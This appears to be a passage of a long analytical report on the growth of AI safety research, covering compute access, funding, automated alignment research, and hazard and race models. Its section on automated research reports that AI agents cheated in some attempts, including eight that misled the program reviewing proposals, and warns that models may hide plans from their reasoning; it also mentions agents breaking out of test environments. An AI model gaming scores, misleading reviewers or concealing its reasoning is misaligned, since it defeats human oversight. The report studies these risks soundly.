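Relabelling has a similar effect. Someone who has spent years studying hostile inputs to image classifiers can present the next paper as AI safety by changing a sentence in the abstract. A language model that classifies papers by title and abstract alone can then count it as safety research, which raises the safety share even though the research hasn't changed.

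An older list of papers, the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, dealt with this by selecting papers by motive. Its compilers wanted research that would not have happened if nobody cared about the safety of transformative AI. One of them thought that a paper by Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety researcher, was high quality but would probably fail this test because someone would have done similar work anyway. The test excludes relabelled papers, but it also excludes useful research by people with other motives, and it requires guessing what researchers would otherwise have done.

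Relabelling would have to be extremely common to account for the whole rise since 2019. If 80% of the 2026 safety papers were relabelled and none of the 2019 ones were, the remaining 200 papers would still be 1.7% of the total, five times the 2019 share. Relabelling could more easily account for the rise since 2024. If half of the 2026 safety papers were relabelled and none of the 2024 ones were, safety's share would not have risen. Alignment training is the category to check first, since the same methods often make a model both safer and more useful to customers.

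Citations are a rough measure of quality, which paper counts ignore. Safety articles in ETO's 2018–2023 data were cited 28 times on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This suggests that people are reading the growing number of safety papers, but a well-cited method may do nothing about the most serious risks. The conference team considered scoring each paper for its relevance to extreme risks but decided against it because language models were poor at the task and human judges sometimes disagreed.

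## Computing power: what researchers outside the companies can run

Paper counts and headcounts don't measure how much computing power a project needs, so independent researchers can write a growing share of AI papers while losing the ability to study the systems that worry them most. Their research is limited by the computing power they can afford and the access that companies give them. More money helps them get computing power but often doesn't help them get access.

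### Which questions need a frontier model

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to correct ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Most of the experiments used open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. These models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each attempt to retrain one took about 30 minutes on one NVIDIA H200 chip, an amount of computing that many university groups could afford.

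In another experiment, an agent worked on an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not released that checkpoint, so an outside group would have needed the company's permission to do the experiment, however many chips it had.

| What the research needs | Example | Can outsiders do it? |
|---|---|---|
| No model, or very little computing | Proofs about when a training method is safe | Yes |
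| Paid access to a finished model | Testing whether hostile prompts defeat its safeguards | Yes, on the company's terms |
| A model's weights (its learned parameters) | Retraining a small model to be less deceptive | Yes, if the weights are open |
| Unreleased checkpoints or training records | Finding the stage of training at which a fault appeared | Only with the company's help |
| A frontier-scale training run | Training two frontier models differently and comparing them | Not on present budgets |

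Companies have become less open about the lower rows of the table. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

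Funders often respond by supporting research that doesn't need this access. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the company's gift to the British government's Alignment Project partly as support for conceptual work that people can do outside frontier developers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists 60 projects in the first round. Even if they shared the whole £27 million fund, they would average £450,000 each, which is plenty for theory or small experiments but far too little to train a frontier model.

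This division of labour makes sense for theory, where a company has little advantage beyond money. It works less well for checking a company's claims about its training, because the company's employees have the most access.

### How large the gap is

Companies overtook universities in building the largest AI models years ago. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of these models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which also includes models that are historically important or widely cited. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies alone produced 87, or 92%, universities alone produced one, and the two collaborated on five. The 92% doesn't show that universities have recovered since 2021, because a notable model need not be large.

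In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the share of computing power owned by companies rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading machine grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's machines, but the shift in ownership is too large to attribute to missing data.

World AI computing capacity has grown even faster, by 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. It has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million NVIDIA H100s, older chips that researchers use as a unit of measurement. Independent safety researchers must therefore more than triple their computing power every year to keep their share. Few of them publish how much they use, so only a rough test is possible.

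This estimate assumes that outside researchers spend a constant fraction of their grants on computing and that all outside funding grows as fast as Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving forecasts that its commitments will grow by a factor of 2.8 in 2026. In that case, the researchers' share of computing rises if a dollar buys at least 16% more computing than it did in 2025. If funding instead grows by a factor of only 2.2, as in the earlier estimate of payments, a dollar would have to buy about 50% more. The share could therefore have risen or fallen in 2026, although it almost certainly fell in the years when safety funding grew by around 20%.

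Measuring a laboratory's share of the world's chips has the same weakness as comparing grants with capital expenditure, because not all of those chips are used for research. That share is also irrelevant to whether a laboratory can reproduce a frontier training run, which depends more on the size of the run.

### Attempts to close the gap

Governments, a chipmaker and a philanthropic funder have each tried to give outside researchers more computing power. The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. It offers American researchers computing time, data and models from government agencies and companies. Because it supports AI research in general, it raises safety research's share of AI computing only if safety projects get a larger share of the resource's computing than they have of AI computing overall.

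On 14 October 2026, NVIDIA promised computing worth $50 million a year for five years specifically for AI safety and security research in Britain, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. NVIDIA will pay for access through cloud companies based in Britain, but it has not yet settled the providers, technical design or commercial terms. Most of the computing will go to the wider British safety and security community. The rest will support Imperial College London and two new laboratories, led by the University of Oxford and University College London.

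The programme is for research on agents, including how to secure them and how to protect open models, but its scope may turn out to be wider. The Oxford laboratory, for example, develops AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people, and the University College London laboratory explores new open-source designs for AI. Some of that work could count as safety research under a broad definition but as capabilities research under a narrow one.

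$50 million would keep about 2,300 H100 chips running for a year if each one costs $2.50 an hour. That would be a very large resource for most university groups, but it is 0.013% of the world computing capacity that Stanford HAI reports. Anthropic spent about $50 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

Because the programme's annual value is fixed in dollars, the computing it provides could grow while its share of world capacity shrinks. If the price of computing fell 30% a year, British researchers would get about four times as much computing in the fifth year as in the first. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be almost 120 times as large by then, and the programme's share would have fallen by 96%. Even if world capacity only doubled each year, the share would fall by about three-quarters.

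Six days before the British announcement, NVIDIA (2026) had promised $1 billion over five years for American science. The money is for universities, quantum computing and cloud companies that serve the government, and none of it is specifically for safety. The company has not published a breakdown, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*. Lilly also points out that such gifts encourage the next generation of researchers to build on NVIDIA's chips and software, and this is probably true in Britain too.

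#### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the aim as putting rigorous alignment research on a "(closer to) even footing with the frontier labs". Of the total, $108 million is certain, and part of that is for grants to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs.

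Resolution will spend its computing budget on AI systems that help with theoretical reasoning and on chips for small and medium experiments. It has ruled out large training runs. Resolution also has to budget for salaries well above the nonprofit norm, though it won't try to match the equity that frontier developers offer their staff.

The grant would cover just over three days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, so "even footing" can't mean equal resources. It could mean that researchers working on a theoretical question no longer have to wait for money or chips, which is a much cheaper goal. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation, which fits that aim.

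### When computing power does the research

Resolution's plan assumes that AI can do part of a researcher's job. If it can, a laboratory with more computing power can also have more researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a paper on an earlier Anthropic experiment, argues that the number of human researchers limits progress in alignment. In the experiment, AI agents did better than people on the open problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

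Chen and colleagues tried the idea on a wider range of problems. They ran five Claude Opus 4.8 agents on each of the ten faults. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method, wrote it up and retrained a small model. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, and the agent started again. The agents shared their results with each other and had up to 48 hours.

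Several rules made cheating harder. The agents could not see the test questions, use benchmark data for training or have the small model copy a stronger one. Another copy of Claude read their code before each run. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

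For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human method, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human methods closed 20%. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

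The contest favoured the agents. The human researchers couldn't test their ideas and try again, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably included some luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier developers, with more time and resources, might have done better than the people they recruited.

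The cost difference is harder to explain away. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that the human researchers received. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one person's eight hours. Even with an H200 for each agent at an assumed $4 an hour, the total would be under $2,000 per fault. (This leaves out the people who built the system and checked the benchmarks.)

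#### The experiment on Claude Opus 4.8

In the experiment on the unreleased checkpoint, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is the most important result for the comparison between companies and outsiders, because it suggests that a company could use one model to help align the next. But it is less impressive than the two percentages suggest, because the checkpoint had already had some alignment training and the agent was trying to raise its score on Petri, the same auditing tool that produced the 65%. Anthropic's production training also had to address many problems outside the ten faults.

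#### What automation would do to the independent share

Independent researchers made up 65% of technical safety staff in McAleese's 2025 headcount. If they kept that share of the human work but controlled only 5% of the computing power used for automated safety research, their share of all safety research would fall as AI agents did more of it.

| Part of safety research done by agents | Independent share |
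|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Half | 35% |
| 90% | 11% |
| All | 5% |

The 5% is invented, and the real figure depends on how companies use their chips. If outsiders had 0.1% of all computing power and used all of it for safety, while companies used 1% of theirs, outsiders would have about 9% of the computing used for safety. If companies used 20% of theirs, the proportion OpenAI once promised to safety, the outsiders' share would drop to 0.5%. Safety research would have far more computing in total, so a fall in the independent share caused by automation is not necessarily bad, though it would leave a smaller share of the work to people who don't depend on the companies.

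#### Research that agents can't check

The calculation also assumes that additional computing produces additional sound research. That is most plausible when a benchmark can score the result, as in Chen and colleagues' study. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the version on Anthropic's blog a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's term "well-characterized" describes the faults they studied more fairly. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and some dangerous faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

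Much of alignment research has no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents, even if they weren't trying to sabotage the research, could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't. Irving, who leads Resolution, co-wrote the paper, which describes the main danger in automating the kind of theory Resolution wants to speed up.

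If people have to check the results, their time limits how much research a laboratory can complete, and buying more chips will mostly add to the results waiting to be checked. Researchers outside the companies would then keep more of their share of research, because their share of the people is much larger than their share of the computing power.

AI agents sometimes cheat, which makes checking their work more necessary. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it misled the program that reviewed proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the agents often revealed their plans in their written reasoning, and a future model that left its plans out of that reasoning would be harder to catch.

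Chen and colleagues also expect harder faults to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Each test would then need far more computing power than a half-hour training run, and alignment could fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Laboratories with few chips would run short of computing power first.

### Open models and cheaper computing

However, outsiders can do more and better research without keeping a constant share of the world's chips. A group that can run ten times as many experiments as it could three years ago is better off, even if a company can run a hundred times as many as it could then.

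Chen and colleagues' main experiments support the reply. They used freely available models, and Anthropic has released the system that runs the agents, so a small nonprofit could now repeat much of the work. The researchers also ran 12 agents for a week on an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. At $4 an hour each, the agents would cost about $8,000, although the chips to train a model of that size would add much more.

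Small models are also getting better. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI. Outside researchers can use a model like this to study behaviour that only the largest systems would have shown a few years earlier.

The agents in the study were copies of Claude, which weakens the reply. An outside laboratory that used them would be buying its research labour from Anthropic, a company it might want to investigate. Anthropic sets the price and terms, and can give its own staff a better model first. Open-weight agents would remove that dependence, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether they do the job as well.

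It is also uncertain how far results from small models apply to large ones. The agents' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the originals, or about 33 billion parameters, but the largest models with published sizes have about a trillion. Cheap experiments on small models, however many researchers ran, would miss a fault that appears only in models of that size.

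## Growth models: when the total matters and when the ratio matters

A fall in safety research's share of AI research does harm if a larger AI industry needs more safety work, or if faster AI development leaves less time for that work. If neither is true, only the total amount of safety work matters. Three simplified cases show why people who agree about the growth figures can still disagree about whether to worry.

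### A fixed list of problems

Suppose making AI safe means solving a fixed list of problems, and everyone can reuse a solution once someone has published it. A proof that a training method is safe under certain conditions comes close to being such a solution, because nobody has to prove it again for the next model.

Safety's share of AI research is then irrelevant, because the list is the same length whether AI research is a hundred or ten thousand times larger than safety research. If safety research grows faster, the list gets finished sooner, however fast AI research grows.

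This case makes the strong assumptions that developers will use the solutions, although competition may give them reasons not to, and that no catastrophe will happen before researchers finish the list.

### The same list with a deadline

Now suppose researchers have to finish the list before AI systems become dangerous. The total still matters, but only work done by then counts.

The numbers here are illustrative. The list takes 10,000 researcher-years, which is an invented figure. The field starts with 1,100 people and grows 21% a year, both taken from McAleese's headcounts (although the 21% is for technical staff only). If the workforce steps up once a year, then

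work done after n years = 1,100 × (1.21ⁿ − 1) / 0.21

and the field finishes after about 5.6 years.

| Deadline | Researcher-years done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5,990 | 4,010 short |
| 5 years | 8,350 | 1,650 short |
| 6 years | 11,200 | 1,200 to spare |

If faster AI progress moves the deadline from six years to five, safety researchers fail even though they do as much work each year as before. The year they lose would have been their most productive, because the field is largest at the end, and it accounts for a quarter of the six-year total.

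To meet the five-year deadline, the field would have to grow about 30% a year or start with 20% more people. At 40% a year, the growth rate of McAleese's total count, it would finish in 4.5 years. The headcounts are therefore too uncertain to tell whether the field would meet this deadline.

Safety researchers can also finish in time while their share of AI research shrinks. Suppose the deadline comes when annual AI research reaches ten times its present size. If AI research grows 35% a year, that takes 7.7 years. Safety's share falls by almost half before researchers finish the list, but they finish two years before the deadline. If AI research grows 60% a year, the deadline comes after 4.9 years, before they have finished.

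*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a more detailed version of this problem for a single frontier developer. A regulator promises that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no AI capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up. At full speed, the most dangerous stage of development lasts 18 months, so the developer has at most 30 months to complete it.

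In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17.2 months if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take over 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises. Gan based these figures on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, rather than on measurements.

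Slowing down carries its own risk. Gan separates the danger of using a powerful model, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. A slower schedule means more months of use but doesn't change the danger from training. If use carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, an extra year adds about 11%. The delay is worth it only if safety research during that year reduces risk by more than that.

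Early safety work may delay development less than it seems to, because computing power keeps growing. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that spent the first year entirely on safety could then follow its original capability schedule, one year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

### Work that grows with AI

In the third case, each new model or large deployment needs its own tests, monitoring and repairs. Twice as many deployments need twice as much safety work, so the ratio matters. If safety staff grow 21% a year and deployments grow 35%, the staff time available for each deployment falls by 10% a year. After five years it is down 42%, even though the workforce is 2.6 times its original size.

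The ratio has to compare safety research with whatever creates the need for it, which is rarely AI spending. A company that spends ten times as much on a single training run still has one model to test, though the tests may be harder. A fall in safety grants relative to data-centre spending is therefore weak evidence that each model gets less attention from safety researchers.

Most safety research mixes reusable and recurring work. Anyone can reuse a good method for monitoring AI agents, but someone has to review the alerts from every company that runs agents. Chen and colleagues' agents found fixes on small models that also worked on somewhat larger ones, so some safety work may carry over to later systems.

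Solutions can also go out of date. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a fifth of the work already done becomes useless at the start of every year because AI systems have changed. The field then needs about 7.5 years, instead of 5.6, to build up 10,000 researcher-years of useful work. With a constant workforce of 1,100, the useful total would level off at 5,500 and never reach 10,000.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows with the share of computing power that a developer devotes to safety, regardless of the amount. If the share stays at 5%, the computing power used for safety doubles every six months, but knowledge grows no faster. This assumption is reasonable if experiments on each larger model need proportionally more computing power, but it is too pessimistic for theory, which needs very little.

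### A formula for the hazard rate

Real risks probably combine these cases, and economists have a formula that allows for it. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled an economy that produces ordinary consumption and also safety, which covers everything from nuclear treaties to laboratory protection. Consumption raises the hazard rate and safety lowers it:

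hazard rate = constant × C^ε / H^β

C is total consumption, H is total safety output, and the exponents ε (epsilon) and β (beta) set how strongly C and H, respectively, affect the hazard. If ε is 1, doubling consumption doubles the hazard. If β is 2, doubling safety output cuts the hazard to a quarter.

The exponents ε and β determine whether the total or the ratio matters. If ε is zero, consumption has no effect on the hazard and only the total amount of safety matters. If ε and β are equal, the hazard depends only on the ratio of consumption to safety. For other values, both the ratio and the overall scale matter.

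Taking logarithms gives the growth of the hazard:

hazard growth = ε × consumption growth − β × safety growth

So the hazard falls only if

safety growth / economic growth > ε / β

where economic growth means growth in consumption. (The rule is exact for continuous growth rates. A yearly rate of 21% is about 19% in continuous terms.)

In Aschenbrenner's model, if a fixed share of workers and scientists goes into safety, consumption and safety grow at the same rate, so the hazard falls if β is larger than ε and rises if it is smaller. If the two exponents are equal, the hazard stays constant, which makes a catastrophe certain eventually. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of one within a century is 63%. If the hazard instead starts at 1% and falls 8% a year, the chance over all future time is about 12%.

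#### Applying the formula to AI

Aschenbrenner's formula describes the whole economy. The next calculation, which is not Aschenbrenner's, adapts the formula by replacing consumption with AI output and safety output with safety research. It measures the growth of safety research by headcount and assumes that AI output grows 35% a year.

| ε | β | Yearly change in hazard, safety growing 21% | Yearly change in hazard, safety growing 40% |
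|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Up 12% | Down 4% |
| 1 | 2 | Down 8% | Down 31% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Up 23% | Up 14% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | Up 6% | Up 2% |

With safety growing 21%, the hazard falls only if β is at least 1.6 times ε. The last row uses the illustrative exponents from Aschenbrenner's simulation.

Publication counts give a different result. Safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, while all accepted papers rose 38%. If both exponents are 1, that would cut the hazard by about a third in a year. Neither paper counts nor headcounts measure what makes AI dangerous, so the formula can't settle the argument until someone chooses its inputs.

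The formula also breaks down when safety research is close to zero, because the hazard becomes infinite. Safety funding grew more than sixtyfold between 2014 and 2024, according to estimates by the Centre for Effective Altruism and McAleese. With β at 1, that growth alone would have cut the hazard by 98%, which is hard to believe. The formula may work for modest changes around the field's present size, but not for its whole history.

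### How the later version differs

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rewrote the model under the same title and gave the letters new meanings:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume. They consume a fraction x of that and give up the rest for safety. Here β measures how much the hazard falls when people consume a smaller fraction, so it isn't comparable with the β of 2019. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive and that β is larger than α.

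This version is harsher about a constant share. If x stays the same, the hazard rises for as long as technology advances. It falls only if x shrinks fast enough:

yearly fall in x > (α / β) × technology growth

If α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows 2% a year, x has to fall by more than 1% a year, but consumption can still grow by almost 1% a year.

In the 2019 version, a constant share could be enough if β was larger than ε. The difference comes from the assumptions, not from new evidence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner wanted to grant that technology has made the world more dangerous so far and would keep doing so if policy didn't change.

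A different formula could make relative growth much less important. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a version in which the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. If AI output grows by a constant percentage, its logarithm rises by only a fixed amount each year. If safety research reduced that hazard as it does in Aschenbrenner's 2019 formula, any steady percentage growth in safety would eventually lower the hazard, however fast AI grew.

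#### Whether faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually lowers total risk, partly because the world spends less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and lasts 20 years, the total chance is 18%. Passing through it in ten years cuts that to just under 10%. Another reason is that richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

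This result differs from the deadline example, where faster AI made things worse, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that every technology speeds up equally, including those that make the world safer. In the deadline example, AI speeds up but safety research doesn't.

They give an example of the uneven case, in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows slowly enough, the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity may survive. Above a certain growth rate, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

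So the dispute is partly about whether faster AI also speeds up safety research. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that it can where good tests exist, but it may help much less where people have to check the results.

The latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) has a more cautious conclusion: the risk-minimising growth rate is usually above zero, because dangerous technology already exists and stagnation isn't safe. This is an argument against stopping all technological progress, but it doesn't show that AI should advance as fast as possible.

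### Diminishing returns

These calculations treat twice as many researchers as twice as much safety, which is too generous if they duplicate each other's work or if the easy problems go first. Aschenbrenner's 2019 model allows for both:

new ideas per year = (scientists)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

If λ (lambda) is below 1, doubling the number of scientists less than doubles the number of new ideas. If φ (phi) is negative, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the long run, the stock of ideas grows at λ / (1 − φ) times the growth rate of the scientific workforce.

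With λ at 0.5 and φ at zero, if the number of safety researchers grows 21% a year, safety knowledge grows only about 10% a year. In the AI example where β was 2, the hazard would then rise 12% a year instead of falling 8%. But AI research has diminishing returns too. If they are equally steep, AI output grows 16% a year instead of 35%, and the hazard falls about 4%. Diminishing returns reverse the result only if they are steeper for safety than for capabilities.

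Nobody knows whether safety research and consumption research have the same returns. Aschenbrenner assumes they do, for lack of evidence that they differ. Under that assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable if consumption's effect on the hazard (ε) exceeds safety's effect (β) by too much. Using a range of estimates for the whole economy, the threshold is somewhere between 1.5 and 3 times β. If ε is above the threshold, even putting almost everyone to work on safety would not prevent catastrophe.

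*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

The deadline is less decisive when the amount of work on the list is uncertain. Suppose the list could take anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 researcher-years, with the true figure equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. With the same 1,100 people and 21% growth, the field has a 52% chance of finishing within six years and a 46% chance within five. Losing a year therefore lowers the chance of success by about six percentage points, whereas in the earlier example it turned certain success into certain failure. Doubling the total work the field does adds 15 points,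 so even a very large increase in funding can't guarantee success.

### When to do the work

A researcher-year can also be worth more at one time than another. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the reasons to work early with the reasons to wait. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. People see a distant problem poorly, so they may spend years on the wrong part of it or on something others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

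Other work is better done early. Changing a field's direction helps more before it has gone far the wrong way, and people trained early have more years to use their training. Recruiting can also multiply the amount of work done later. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. If a solution needs six steps that take a year each, adding people can't get it done in five years. Growth makes this worse in the deadline example, because the field does just over half of its five years' work in the last two. Ord was least certain about how much sequence matters.

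Ord was writing when experts in a survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. That left decades for recruiting and training to produce results. A closer date favours direct research, because people can see the problem more clearly and new recruits have less time to contribute.

Cotton-Barratt makes a related case for preparing for AI that arrives early. Fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra researcher matters more if returns diminish. Researchers at Ord's institute gave rough estimates for two scenarios, AI within 20 years and AI in the five decades after that. They thought the early scenario was about a fifth as likely as the late one, but that safety would receive ten times as much work if AI came late. Using the median estimates, direct work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as work on the late one.

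A second model, which counted only how work today leads to more work later, favoured the late scenario by about half. Both results depend on the odds people gave in 2015 for early versus late arrival. If the two were equally likely, both models would favour the early scenario, the first by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1.

Growth models usually imply that more resources go to safety as society gets richer. Aschenbrenner's simulation covers 1,600 years, so people have centuries to change their priorities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a takeoff of about 18 months and finds instead that a developer should do more of its safety work near the start. Knowledge gained early protects every later model, and waiting for more computing power doesn't help, because learning depends on the share of computing power spent on safety. If AI advances that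 quickly, Gan's timing is the better guide, since a society can't rely on getting richer first.

### Differential technological development

If the hazard depends on two growth rates, people can try to change either one. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom considered technologies that help attack and defence equally to be broadly neutral for security.

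The order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help control nanotechnology but not the other way round. His essay therefore listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, despite its dangers.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a method for governments and funders. The method covers safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful, defensive technologies, which protect against it, and substitutes, which do the same job at less risk. Their main example of a technology deliberately developed sooner is clean energy. The method works only if people can predict what a technology will do and change when it arrives, both of which Sandbrink and colleagues find are sometimes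 possible.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones, because bans have a mixed record. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and one authority can enforce the rules, and tend to fail when it is cheap to copy or many people have strong reasons to want it. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, which makes it easier to control, but several companies and governments badly want it.

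In Aschenbrenner's formula, if ε and β are equal, a 10% increase in safety research lowers the hazard about as much as a 10% cut in AI. For a safety field of 1,100 people, the increase means hiring 110. If more than 100,000 people work on capabilities, as Benjamin Todd once suggested, the cut means removing over 10,000. Even if Todd's figure is ten times too high, the cut involves about ten times as many people as the increase. This advantage depends on safety research being small, and the formula is least reliable when it is small.

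Gan's second paper tests the choice within one developer. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff. The best rule Gan tested that could also slow capability research does less than one percentage point better. If customers could lose more services, slowing capability research would become a better option. The 75% starting point is again a worked example from the AI Futures Project, but the result is similar when the chance starts at 25%, in which case it falls to 14%.

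Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which can offset its benefit. If 1% more safety research also raises AI output by s%, then in the adapted formula the extra research increases the hazard when s is larger than β / ε. With equal exponents, a 1% increase in safety research would have to raise AI output by more than 1%. Safety research as a whole is very unlikely to have that large an effect because the field is so small, but a single training method that every developer adopts could come much closer to the threshold.

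### Measuring the exponents

Nobody has measured ε or β for AI or, as Gan points out, how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Even for the whole economy, Aschenbrenner couldn't find good data on safety spending. The 2019 paper argues that ε is probably larger than β because technology seems to have become more dangerous while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen. That judgment covers nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered diseases as well as AI, so it may not hold for AI alone.

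Researchers could estimate the exponents from small failures, such as agents breaking out of test environments, by comparing the number of failures per model or per hour of use with each developer's safety effort. They can't use catastrophes, because they would need many cases and waiting for even one would be too late. The method assumes that small failures respond to safety work in the same way as catastrophic ones, which may be false.

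Such a comparison could easily mislead. Developers may hire more safety staff when their models start to look dangerous, which would make safety work seem useless or even harmful. A change in safety staffing unrelated to the models, such as a sudden budget cut, would be better evidence.

The two exponents are also hard to separate when safety and AI both grow steadily. If safety grows 21% a year, AI grows 35% and the hazard rises 12%, the data would fit exponents of 1 and 1 as well as they would fit an ε of 0.5 and a β of about 0.2. To separate them, researchers would need periods or companies in which safety and AI grew at very different relative speeds.

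Other parts of the problem are easier to measure. A laboratory could apply the same fix to several generations of models and record how much of the benefit remains, which would show how quickly safety knowledge goes out of date. Companies could publish how many staff hours they spend testing each new model. If the hours per model stay flat or fall while safety standards hold, more of the work is reusable. If the hours rise with every release, the ratio of safety staff to models matters more.

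## Race models: what competition does to safety work

More safety research doesn't always make AI systems safer, because developers decide how to use it. A developer that learns how to make a model less dangerous can release the same model at lower risk, or a more powerful model at the old level of risk. If it fears losing to a competitor, it may well choose the more powerful model. The hazard formulas don't include this choice. In them, safety research lowers the hazard as soon as it is done.

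Competition can also reduce the amount of safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race in which every side badly wanted to win would divert time and resources from that research. Race models mostly leave out this effect and focus on what developers do with the safety knowledge they have.

### Racing to the precipice

The simplest race model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed:

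score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the outcome because those teams never finish building their AIs.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

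Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses

safety = µ / (e × number of teams)

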